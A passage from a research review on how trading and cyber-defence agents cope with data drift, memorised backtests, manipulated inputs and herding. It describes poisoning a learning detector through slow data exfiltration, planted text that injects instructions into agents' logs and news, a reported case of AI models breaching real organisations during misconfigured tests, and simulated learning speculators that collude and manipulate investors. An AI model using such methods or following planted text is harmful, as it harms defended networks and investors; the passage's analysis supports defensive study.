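On Bitcoin, the conservative policy controlled trading for most of the test, and its share grew as the data moved further from the training period. This is how a system designed to detect unfamiliar conditions should behave, but it also means that within months conditions were beyond what the trained learners could handle. Removing the threshold made the agent less profitable on Bitcoin, which suggests that the handovers helped. But a policy that rarely trades also reduces trading costs and avoids many bad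 trades, regardless of when or why it is used. A comparison with handovers at random times, covering the same share of the test, would have shown whether the autoencoders triggered them at the right moments. Qin and colleagues offer one example, from July 2023, when the system encountered unfamiliar states and closed its BNB position before the price fell.

### Retraining intrusion and malware detectors

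Security researchers use the term concept drift for a change in the data that a model has to classify. Both ordinary traffic and attacks change. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) used several months of traffic from a large company in early 2026, during which ordinary traffic shifted and new attack patterns appeared. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial. Most of the evidence concerns detectors, which label traffic or files as harmful or harmless. Defender agents depend on their alerts, so an outdated detector misleads even an agent with a good policy.

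The usual routine is to retrain after a drift alarm and put the new model into service. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, point out that the alarm shows only that traffic has changed, not whether the new model is better than the old one. They tested the routine on three public collections of network traffic, starting with a model trained on 2,000 examples of attacks and 2,000 of harmless traffic. The table shows how much always installing the retrained model changed accuracy, compared with never replacing the original. Accuracy is the average of the percentages correct on attacks and on harmless traffic.

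| Traffic | Examples per class for retraining | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift, false alarms only | 512 | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| No drift, false alarms only | 2,000 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Gradual drift | 512 | +8.90 | +2.13 | +1.44 |

Without drift, replacing the model hurt performance only because the new model had been trained on a quarter of the data. Under real drift, replacing the model clearly helped, even with the smaller training set. In a final version of the drift test, which kept identical records out of both training and test data, the larger set added another 0.4 to 1.7 points, mainly by reducing false positives. Small details of the update can matter more than its timing. On ToN-IoT, replacing the model produced a gain of 1.0 points, but a loss of 5.0 when the new model had to reuse the old model's input scaling.

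Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also checked each new model on 32 labelled examples before installing it. The check helped a lot when the new model was at a disadvantage, but otherwise had no detectable average benefit. The small sample probably explains this. For a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy measured on 32 examples has a standard error of about five points, so the check can detect a collapse but not a one-point difference. Collapses occurred with the reused scaling, where seven of thirty test streams lost more than ten points.

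The harm appeared only in traffic streams that the researchers had assembled from pools of records. When they replayed real traffic in its original order, always updating did at least as well as never updating in all thirteen replays. For a team with enough fresh labelled data, a needless update therefore seems less risky than a missed one.

Retraining only after an alarm may still save work. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, sorted 23,190 Android malware samples by date into batches of 50. They compared a model that was never retrained, one retrained on every batch and one retrained only after an alarm. Their alarms need no labels, and the most successful one draws a boundary around typical samples and goes off when the ratio of samples outside it to samples inside it changes too much. The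 models retrained after alarms were far more accurate than those never retrained and only slightly less accurate than those retrained on every batch.

However, Berruz Chungata and colleagues did not test retraining on a fixed schedule, such as every fifth batch, so the saving may come from retraining less often rather than from choosing the right times to retrain. They also tuned the models' settings on the test samples, which they acknowledge makes the accuracies an upper bound. The task was to tell families of malware apart, not to tell malware from harmless software.

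### When labels arrive late

Both studies retrained on correct labels that were available as soon as they were needed. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that methods for handling drift generally assume such immediate access to labels, but production systems rarely have it. An analyst has to investigate an alert before anyone knows whether it was an attack. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), drift is also most likely to go unnoticed during the wait for labels.

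Retraining more often doesn't remove the loss caused by delayed labels. Suppose a detector's performance drops one percentage point for every month its training data age, and labels take three months to arrive. With monthly retraining, the newest labelled data are three months old when a model goes into service and four months old when the next one replaces it, so the loss grows from three points to four. With weekly retraining, the loss still starts at three points and grows to about 3.25.

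Experts can shorten the wait by labeling a few samples immediately, usually the most unusual ones. *Trident* (2026) describes this as effective but slow and expensive. *ADAPT* (2025) instead trains a malware detector partly on its own predictions, known as pseudo-labels, and reports that this maintains accuracy as threats change. The risk is that the model learns its own mistakes. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite work by Kan and colleagues in which a self-updating malware detector got worse as it retrained on unverified labels. *When Does Oversampling Help?* describes a more modest option, which is to revise predictions for cases still awaiting labels whenever labels for other cases improve the model. This can correct a verdict while an investigation is still open, but it doesn't improve the first verdict.

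### What continued learning can get wrong

Unlike a malware detector, a trading agent learns the outcome of its decisions within minutes or days, but that outcome is mostly noise. For example, an agent might choose each month between two independent strategies of equal volatility, one with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the other with a ratio of zero. If it follows last month's winner, it picks the better strategy only 58% of the time and pays trading costs whenever it switches. Comparing a full year of returns raises this to 76%, but by then the market may have changed. A reinforcement learner that updates its weights on recent profits makes the same tradeoff implicitly, through its learning rate and the length of history it trains on.

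New learning can also overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Farooq and Kunz's specialists lost some of their skill against their first opponent when they retrained on another. This matters because old conditions can return. *SEED* (2026) notes that malware families and their features often persist, evolve and reappear. Markets also return to calm after a crisis. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to update an intrusion detector, which differ in what they preserve. Retraining from scratch on recent data discards everything learned from older data. Adjusting the existing weights keeps some of that knowledge, but there is no guarantee which parts. Updating a group of classifiers over time can balance old knowledge with new.

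Some of the trading studies include this kind of protection. When Moret and Lillo trained their agent further on difficult scenarios, they added a penalty of 0.001 times the squared distance between its new weights and its old ones. Qin and colleagues updated mainly the learner that already predicted a new experience best, so that training on a crash would not worsen the learner used for rallies. Both studies used these methods only in training and froze the agents for testing, so neither shows how the protection works in live use. Keeping an agent close to its old weights also makes it adapt more slowly when conditions change permanently.

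The most serious risk comes from opponents who know the agent is learning. *Trident* reports that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, which lets them adjust a program before they release it. An opponent can also feed the learner misleading data. Suppose a detector keeps a running average of how much data a server sends out each day, starting at 100 gigabytes, and flags any day that exceeds the average by more than 30. Each new day moves the average 5% of the way towards that day's total. An intruder who copies out just enough data to keep the daily total 29 gigabytes above the average raises the average by 1.45 gigabytes a day. After ten weeks the average has doubled without setting off an alarm. A fixed limit of 130 gigabytes would have caught the intruder on the second day.

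An agent with a frozen policy still faces this risk if it infers its situation from what others do. In the two-regime market, three buy orders raised the market maker's belief in a buy-heavy regime from 50% to 92%. A trader who knows this can buy three units, wait for the market maker to raise its quotes, and sell the market maker a much larger amount at the higher price.

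## Language-model agents in live markets and security work

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language-model agent usually isn't trained on its task. Instead, its designer describes the account or network in a prompt. The agent therefore can't learn a simulator's quirks through practice, and it can read a description of a new host without being redesigned. But it also hasn't practiced weighing a false alarm against a compromised host.

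A language-model agent may apply what the model learned about past markets and intrusions where that knowledge no longer fits. It also takes in text written by other people, some of whom may want to mislead it. Its outputs vary from run to run as well. In tests reported in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), returns from two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, over periods of ten months to a year. That implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between runs. Telling apart two models whose average returns differ by four points would therefore take about ten runs of each, even on the same days in the same market.

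### When a backtest measures memory

A model trained on text up to 2025 may have learned that Meta's shares collapsed in 2022. If an agent using that model sells Meta in January of a 2022 backtest, its profit could come from good analysis or from recall, and the backtest can't separate the two. Keeping later prices out of the prompt doesn't prevent recall, because the information would already be in the model's weights.

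Language models can recall past market prices and trends. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 on 2,000 questions about January 2022 to June 2023. For example, one question was about Nvidia's closing price on a particular day, and an answer earned full marks if it was within 1% and half marks if it was within 3%. The models averaged 85% on prices and 90% on price trends.

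Li and colleagues ran five published trading agents, all using GPT-4o, on Nasdaq 100 shares. They compared the middle half of 2021, well before the model's training cutoff of October 2023, with the second half of 2024. The market rose by between 13% and 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50–72% lower in the later period and their Sharpe ratios were 51–62% lower. The model's memory of its training data is a likely cause, but may not be the only one. The agents' designers could have tuned their prompts to older data, which would produce a similar drop without any recall by the model. All five agents traded over the same two periods, so their results aren't five independent tests.

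A cleaner comparison uses models that differ only in whether their training data includes text from after the trading period. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains separate models from scratch, each on text up to a given date. Trades based on their predictions had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 without later text and 3.65 with it. The ratio rose from 3.37 to 3.52 and from 0.86 to 1.46 for two other matched pairs, but another family of models showed no such gain. Where look-ahead had an effect, it inflated the ratio by 4% to 70%. These models are small, and a larger one could memorize more.

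A model that remembers past price moves doesn't necessarily trade on them. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for windows after its training cutoff, where the 95% interval includes zero. But adding companies' real names to market data didn't improve the model's forecasts. Wang also compared 43 pairs of trading runs with names shown and names hidden. The runs with names returned 1.3 points more, but they also had more exposure to the market, which could explain the difference. Memory may matter more for other agents or prompts, so Wang recommends reporting how much a model remembers alongside its trading results.

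Testing a model only on dates after its training cutoff avoids the problem, but the sample is short and can't be used to test later models that have trained on it. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that a model's effective cutoff can be months earlier than the date its vendor reports. In that case, tests after the reported date are still free of memorized outcomes, but comparing results from just before and just after that date will understate the effect of memory.

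Replayed news can also leak future information in a simpler way. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline published at 16:05 is treated as known at that day's 16:00 close. Wang tested a rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad. On 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32% per trade when it used calendar dates and traded from close to close, but lost 0.07% when it used real publication times and traded from the next opening price. Wang's software checks for such leaks by randomising everything after a chosen day and seeing whether earlier prompts change. At first the check missed every one-day leak that Wang planted in the 2026 runs, because the agent did not trade on any of the chosen days.

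### Live trading in 2025

A live test can't leak future prices to an agent, because those prices don't exist yet. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, a live test that ran from 1 August to 30 September 2025 on Tesla, BioMarin Pharmaceutical, Bitcoin and Ether. Agents chose once a day whether to buy, sell or hold, without real money. The study combined five models, since superseded, with four frameworks, the software that supplies a model with information, memory and roles. InvestorAgent is a single agent with a record of its past trades. TradeAgent imitates a trading firm, with analysts, a trader and a risk manager. In HedgeFundAgent, simulated famous investors report to managers. DeepFundAgent uses a memory of earlier portfolio changes. The table gives percentage returns on Tesla. Buying and holding the share earned 46.9%.

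| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | 33.0 | 40.8 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 28.9 |
| TradeAgent | −4.3 | −38.7 | 21.9 | −6.6 | −5.4 |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2 | −29.2 | −29.2 | −29.2 | −29.2 |
| DeepFundAgent | 13.9 | −5.5 | −8.0 | −15.4 | −7.0 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that the framework matters more than the model. The averages for Tesla support this, ranging from −29% to 25% across frameworks but only from −10% to 3% across models. However, the effect of a model depends heavily on the framework. GPT-4.1 was the best model in InvestorAgent and the worst in TradeAgent, where the gap between models reached 61 points.

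HedgeFundAgent's results are weak support for the conclusion. For each of the four assets, its returns, volatility and drawdowns were identical across all five models, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the way it pools many sub-agents. Pooling might make results similar, but figures that match to two decimal places suggest that the choice of model had no influence on its trades, as would be the case if it followed a fixed rule.

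They also claim that the agents consistently outperform buying and holding. On the three assets that rose, only seven of the 60 combinations earned more than the asset itself, and five of those seven were HedgeFundAgent on Ether. On BioMarin, which fell by 7%, 16 of 20 did better, as one would expect from agents that were often out of the market or short. The best result for Tesla, a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 against 6.00 for holding the share, comes from two months of data and has a standard error of about 2.5.

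*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) compared 21 models in the same framework over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model divided its money among 15 American shares and cash, and separately among ten yes-or-no bets on Polymarket. Every model made money in shares, from 1.8% for a Qwen3 model to 6.3% for GPT-4.1, but 17 of the 21 lost money on Polymarket. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained 21% there, while GPT-4.1 lost 34% and the same Qwen3 model lost 58%. The models' Sharpe ratios in shares were almost unrelated to their Sharpe ratios on Polymarket.

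General ability didn't predict returns either. Yu and colleagues compared returns with scores on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, and found a rank correlation of 0.05 for shares and −0.38 on Polymarket. With 21 models, even −0.38 is compatible with no relationship. They also tested whether the agents' decisions were timely by replacing each day's portfolio with an older one. This lowered returns by about two percentage points on Polymarket, but for shares a two-day delay made practically no difference. Yu and colleagues take the test as proof that the agents weren't guessing at random. For shares, the result seems at least as consistent with daily adjustments that added nothing.

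### Newer models and the software around them

*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these live tests, ran from 13 April to 13 May 2026, with simulated accounts of $10,000 and real prices for six cryptocurrencies and 17 American shares. Agents made a decision every four hours. Each of five models traded with a basic set-up and with versions that each added one feature: a large choice of tools, a memory that lasted between decisions, a written set of trading rules, or a team of specialised agents under a manager. The table shows returns in per cent, with no result for two combinations.

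| | Basic | Tools | Memory | Rules | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.1 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | −2.1 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 3.1 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | – | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

The software set-up again accounts for more of the variation in returns than the model does. Average returns range from 1.4% to 5.8% across set-ups and from 2.4% to 4.6% across models. The effect of the software also depends again on the model, since extra tools raised Grok's return by ten percentage points and lowered Qwen's by four. These figures rest on single returns from one month, so some of the differences are probably luck. Among the accounts with extra tools, the models' ranking by return kept changing during the month, with 21 reversals between pairs of models.

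LiveTradeBench can't settle this question because all its models shared one framework. Together, Agent Market Arena and LiveMACE suggest that a test result applies only to the combination of model and software tested. An operator who swaps in a newer model has changed the agent's policy and should retest it, even if the prompts stay the same.

Zhao and colleagues put more weight on the agents' conduct than on returns, and their records of it are more useful for judging robustness. The memory feature lets an agent adapt without changing its weights, by storing lessons and looking them up later. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one lesson, while Gemini stored 93 and made the poorest use of them. With memory, all five models had smaller average losses in their worst intervals and four had smaller drawdowns, but three earned less. All four models tested in teams of agents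 had deeper drawdowns than in the basic set-up, although three earned more.

The written rules included limits that the agent was never to break. The share of decisions that respected all of them ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini. A common violation was putting too much money into one asset, often because the agent miscalculated the combined effect of its existing holding, its new orders and recent price moves.

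### Where the returns come from

None of these live tests covered a crash. Wang's replay includes three kinds of market but is somewhat less realistic, because every model's training data extend past 2022. Agents chose among 56 large American companies after every fifth market close. The table gives average returns, in per cent, for runs in which company names and dates were hidden.

| | 2026, rising | 2022, falling | 2020, crash and rebound |
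|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 | −3.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | −8.4 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.3 | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | 10.6 |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0 | −5.9 | 67.4 |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1 | −18.6 | 17.2 |

In 2022 the agents lost less than the index mainly because they kept more than half of their money in cash, so the 2022 column is weak evidence that they are robust. In 2020 they sold too late in the crash and bought back too late in the rebound. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. The simple trend-following rule did far better, though its result of 67% is partly due to the list of shares, which consists of companies that are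 large today and so had mostly done well since 2020.

Wang separated each return into the part due to exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares, and a remainder called alpha, which would reflect skill in choosing shares. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. A single run's alpha would have to reach about 14% a year to be significant, so the average over all runs is more informative. That average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes much skill on average unlikely. These were small and mid-sized models with a plain prompt, so the result doesn't rule out skill in a larger model or one with better data.

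Instructions about risk had a clearer effect than any choice of stocks. In Wang's tests, telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets cut its stock allocation by 30 percentage points and its maximum drawdown by nine. A rule in the prompt shifts what an agent does on average, but some decisions still break it, as the violations in LiveMACE show.

### Manipulated prices

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on recorded cryptocurrency prices under four conditions. The baseline leaves the data unchanged. The "noisy" condition adds random price errors with a standard deviation of 2% and occasional jumps in volume to three times the normal level. The "meta" condition combines noise with altered trends and false breakouts, in which the price seems to leave its usual range and then returns. The "adversarial" condition adds false signals aimed at popular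 trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine return, Sharpe ratio, the share of winning trades and drawdown.

| | Baseline | Noisy | Meta | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
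| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Seven other models | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |

Yuan and colleagues think the seven models in the last row look perfectly robust because they hardly traded, or bought once and held, so false signals had no trading decisions to change. Inactivity can be a sensible response to manipulation, but these models behaved the same way when the data were clean. Gemma had the best score on clean data but lost 28 points under random noise.

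The scores give little evidence that agents find deliberate manipulation harder to handle than noise. Four of the five active models scored higher under the adversarial condition than at baseline, with GPT-4o gaining six points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have traded against the false signals. With one run per model and six trading tasks in all, chance explains the result equally well. The false signals were also fixed in advance, whereas a real manipulator can watch how an agent responds and adjust.

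### Text written to mislead

*TraderBench* manipulates numbers, but a language-model agent also reads news, social media, emails and logs, and outsiders write much of that material. For example, an intruder may choose a file name or the contents of a web request that appears in a security log. The planted text can make a false claim, such as a report of an invented takeover or a note that an alert is a routine test. It can also contain an instruction, which the model may follow because it receives its operator's commands and a stranger's text in the same form. A conventional defender that receives only two alert flags per host can't be misled by planted text, although an intruder can still set off false alerts.

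*When Hallucination Costs Millions* (2025) presents cryptocurrency markets as a natural test of this problem, because gaps in regulation allow deception that would be illegal in traditional markets and much of the information is deliberately misleading.

Wang's results suggest that false good news would probably make the tested trading agents buy more readily than false bad news would make them sell. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy shares with favourable news. A rise of one standard deviation in the news score raised the chance of a purchase by between 0.3 and 4.4 percentage points, from an average of 3%. Bad news had no clear effect on sales. The agents sold 31.4% of the holdings with bad news when they could read it and 31.2% when Wang hid it.

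Giving the agents another company's headlines changed their returns by −2.2 points, with an interval from −5.3 to 1.1. This interval is too wide to conclude that wrong news is harmless. Random headlines are also a milder test than headlines chosen to cause a particular trade.

Requiring confirmation is a partial remedy. Wang's software marks a story as confirmed if it appears in a regulatory filing, in the company's own release or in two independent outlets. Two outlets provide much weaker confirmation if one copies the other. Suppose each outlet, checking for itself, would publish 5% of false rumours. If they check separately, both publish one false rumour in 400. If half the time the second outlet copies the first without checking, both publish about one in 38. Agent Market Arena instead gave its agents daily summaries written by another model, and human reviewers checked a sample of them.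 That makes the comparison between agents fairer, but it also removes some of the bad information an agent would meet in ordinary use.

### Defending and attacking networks

In the renumbering test described earlier, a language model playing the attacker nearly always succeeded on an unfamiliar address layout. On the defending side, *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* was by its own account the first study to put language-model and reinforcement-learning defenders together in CAGE Challenge 4. Earlier language-model defenders had worked in single-agent simulations. In one of these, built for the first CAGE challenge, a trained reinforcement learner gave the language model feedback on its actions.

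Cost limits how thoroughly anyone can test such a team. With five defenders and 500 steps, an episode can require 2,500 decisions. If each decision took five seconds and the agents worked in parallel, an episode would last about 42 minutes. Running the 100 episodes that Dudman and Bull used for each learned defender would require up to 250,000 model calls. A shorter test would be cheaper but would miss rare failures. Calling the model only when an alert arrives would save money in quiet periods, but many false alerts would then also increase the cost.

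Some of the failures in the trading records might also occur in a defender. Zhao and colleagues counted tool calls as invalid or ineffective if they had wrong parameters, returned an error or nothing, or repeated a call that had no effect. On average, a third of Grok 4.20's calls were invalid or ineffective, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5.4's. A defender that wastes a third of its actions gives an intruder time to spread. Errors like those in adding up a portfolio could also occur in security work, where a defender has to keep track of which machines it has already isolated or restored. Current models may make these mistakes more or less often in security work, because the tools and the records they must follow are different.

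An agent's environment can also differ from the intended one because testers set it up wrongly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Testers of attacking skill assume that every machine the agent can reach belongs to the exercise. If that is wrong, the actions that would earn a high score harm outsiders, and a more capable agent does more harm. The agent may also struggle to notice the error, because designers try to make simulated organisations look real.

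## When many agents react to the same change

A test of a single agent treats the rest of the market as given. When many similar agents trade at once, their combined response becomes part of each agent's environment. A rule that protects one agent's account can then make the market more dangerous for all the agents.

### A loop of cautious selling

Suppose ten agents each hold 100 units of a share and follow the same kind of risk rule. Each agent sells 20 units in every round when measured volatility is above that agent's limit. All ten measure volatility as the average of the previous estimate and the size of the latest price move. Each unit sold lowers the price by 0.015%. The volatility estimate starts at 1%. Bad news then lowers the price from 100 to 97, which raises the estimate to (1 + 3)/2 = 2%. No further news arrives.

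In one version, every agent has a limit of 1.9%. In the other, the limits run from 1.0% to 2.8% in steps of 0.2 percentage points and also average 1.9%.

| | Identical limits: sellers | Price | Volatility | Spread-out limits: sellers | Price | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the news | – | 97.0 | 2.00% | – | 97.0 | 2.00% |
| Round 1 | 10 | 94.1 | 2.50% | 5 | 95.5 | 1.75% |
| Round 2 | 10 | 91.3 | 2.75% | 4 | 94.4 | 1.48% |
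| Round 3 | 10 | 88.5 | 2.88% | 3 | 93.5 | 1.19% |

If all ten agents have identical limits, the first round of selling moves the price by 3%, as much as the news did. The volatility estimate rises, so all ten sell again. If their limits are spread out, only five sell at first. The price falls by 1.5%, the volatility estimate drops, and fewer agents sell in each later round.

Testing one agent alone would not reveal the problem. Selling its 20 units would move the price by 0.3%, the estimate would fall to 1.15%, and the agent would stop after that one sale.

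Spreading the limits doesn't always reduce selling. If the news had lowered the price by only 2.6%, the estimate would have reached 1.8%. None of the identical agents would have sold, but four of the agents with different limits would have. After a 5% drop, the estimate would have been 3%, above every limit in both groups, and all ten agents would have kept selling until they had nothing left.

Assuming a constant price impact probably understates how far the agents' selling would push the price. When volatility rises, market makers in the Avellaneda–Stoikov model widen their spreads. Robust market makers such as those of Chen and colleagues also post smaller orders, which would leave sellers fewer bids if every market maker did it. But investors who see a price fall without bad news may buy, which would end the loop sooner.

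### August 2007 and May 2010

Similar loops have occurred in real markets, though neither of the two best-known cases involved modern learned agents. In the second week of August 2007, several successful quantitative hedge funds suddenly lost heavily. Without access to the funds' holdings, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, which bought shares that had done badly the day before and sold short those that had done well. The strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on three consecutive days, then gained 5.92% the next day. Its daily standard deviation in 2006 had been 0.52%, so the loss was about 7.6 standard deviations for a three-day period. Funds that traded with borrowed money would have lost several times as much.

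Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds sold quickly, perhaps to meet demands for cash from their lenders. These sales caused losses at other funds with similar portfolios and triggered those funds' own rules for cutting positions. The rebound fits this account, because prices would probably have stayed down if the funds had been reacting to lasting bad news. But the explanation is an inference from simulated returns. Khandani and Lo also considered it incidental that computers had chosen the portfolios. The funds were vulnerable because they held similar positions, which people could also have chosen.

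In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, according to the report by the two American market regulators. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, then recovered after a brief trading halt.

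*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records that identified the account behind every trade in these futures. It found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern when prices fell, holding only small inventories for short periods. They did not cause the selling pressure, but they could not absorb it.

### Thirty investors and one fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, tested whether the design of AI agents affects how they behave in a run on a fund. The fund has 50 investors. Twenty always stay, and the other 30 are AI agents that choose whether to redeem their share now or wait. Redeeming pays 1. If W investors redeem, waiting pays

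2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy. The factor of 1.25 arises because the fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave. At θ = 0.6, waiting pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 do, and 0.79 if the 29 other agents all do. Each agent should therefore do what it expects most of the others to do. Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is always better, and above about 0.76, waiting is always better.

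One group of agents trained for 500,000 episodes with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates each action's value and updates the estimate after every reward. The others were 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1 language model with the same instructions. In some tests, θ was instead the probability that the fund paid out at all, which left the average payoff unchanged. In others, θ affected the payoff as before, but each agent received only its own noisy reading of θ.

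| Condition | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default | All redeem below about 0.56 and stay above it | Disagree between 0.5 and 0.76 |
| θ known, fund may default | Most redeem until θ is around 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| Noisy readings of θ (±0.05) | Some redeem and some stay, with more redeeming than in theory | Close to theory |

The Q-learners' problem with defaults comes from the way they learn. At θ = 0.8, waiting is worth 1.6 on average if everyone waits. With the study's learning rate, each default cuts an agent's estimate of that value by 10%, so five defaults in a row reduce it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1. The chance that any given five episodes all end in default is only 1 in 3,125, but training is long enough that such a run is very likely. The agent then switches to redeeming, and because it experiments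 less and less, it may never find out that waiting was better. Its redemptions also lower the payoff for agents that still wait.

The language model calculated average payoffs correctly, so the risk of default hardly affected it. Its agents disagreed because some expected everyone to choose the outcome best for the group, while others planned for the worst. Noisy private readings made their behaviour more consistent, because they all then reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off.

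The results also depend on settings that a designer could change. At θ = 0.8, the Q-learners with the lowest learning rate mostly kept waiting throughout training. Paying investors 0.75 instead of zero after a default, while keeping the average payoff the same, lowered by about 0.2 the θ at which the Q-learners stopped redeeming. Removing all mention of finance from the language model's prompt led fewer of its agents to redeem.

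This game supports the narrow claim that agents facing the same conditions and pursuing the same goal can produce different collective outcomes because they make decisions differently. It can't show how likely a run on a real fund is. It has no market price, and the language-model agents decide only once. Each group has only one type of agent, and Anand and colleagues leave mixed groups to future work. The study tested only one language model, and real investors would give their agents different instructions and data.

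### Speculators that learn to lead

The agents described so far cause harm by accident, but learning agents could also discover that instability is profitable. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators trained by reinforcement learning, which came to earn higher profits than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication.

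*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a newer study by the same researchers, adds agents that anticipate how their trades will affect later conditions. Its market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who would normally correct mispricing but have limited means to do so. According to Goldstein's (2026) summary, the speculators learn to buy aggressively together, which creates a bubble, and then to sell together, which causes a crash.

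A small example shows why speculators profit more when they trade together. Suppose a share's underlying value stays the same, every 100 units bought or sold move its price by 1, and positive-feedback investors buy 100 units for each rise of 1. Two speculators buy 100 units each, taking the price from 100 to 102. The positive-feedback investors then buy 200 units and take it to 104. The speculators sell everything, which takes the price back to 102. They paid 101 on average and received 103, so each makes 200. A speculator who did this alone would make only 100. The fall prompts the positive-feedback investors to sell their 200 units, which returns the price to 100 and leaves them with a loss of 400.

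Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the new research as showing how AI speculators could manipulate positive-feedback investors. The research studies a modelled market and provides no evidence that deployed agents already do this. The strategy should be harder to learn when these investors change their behaviour or arbitrageurs have more money.

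### Whether different models would help

If firms use different models, their mistakes may partly cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined how far this works. If N agents make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and subtracted the part of each response explained by the gap between price and fair value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, of which 0.010 was shared across the models. Averaging ten such models would reduce the variance only to 0.011, compared with 0.002 if their errors were independent.

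More capable models were also more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude from this that using models from more companies does not address the main cause. The evidence for that is thin. They list two models from each of four companies, so only three of the 21 pairs they compared can have shared a provider. The remainder also includes reactions to price trends and analysts' views, which differed between scenarios. Two good models may agree on these because both respond sensibly, and a weaker model may agree less because its answers are more erratic.

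In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, language-model traders kept prices closer to fair value than random traders did, as long as their information was sound. The researchers then gave every trader commentary that claimed the fair value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. A false story that reaches every agent can do damage, though part of this result comes from the agents following an instruction. Each simulated market used copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have done better.

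Varying the trading framework and the prompt may matter more than varying the model. In Qian and colleagues' live test, returns on Tesla depended more on the framework than on the model, and in Wang's tests one line about risk in the prompt greatly changed how much an agent held in shares. If thousands of users copied the same instruction to hold cash in uncertain markets, their agents might sell at about the same time even if they used different models.

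### The Bank of England's view

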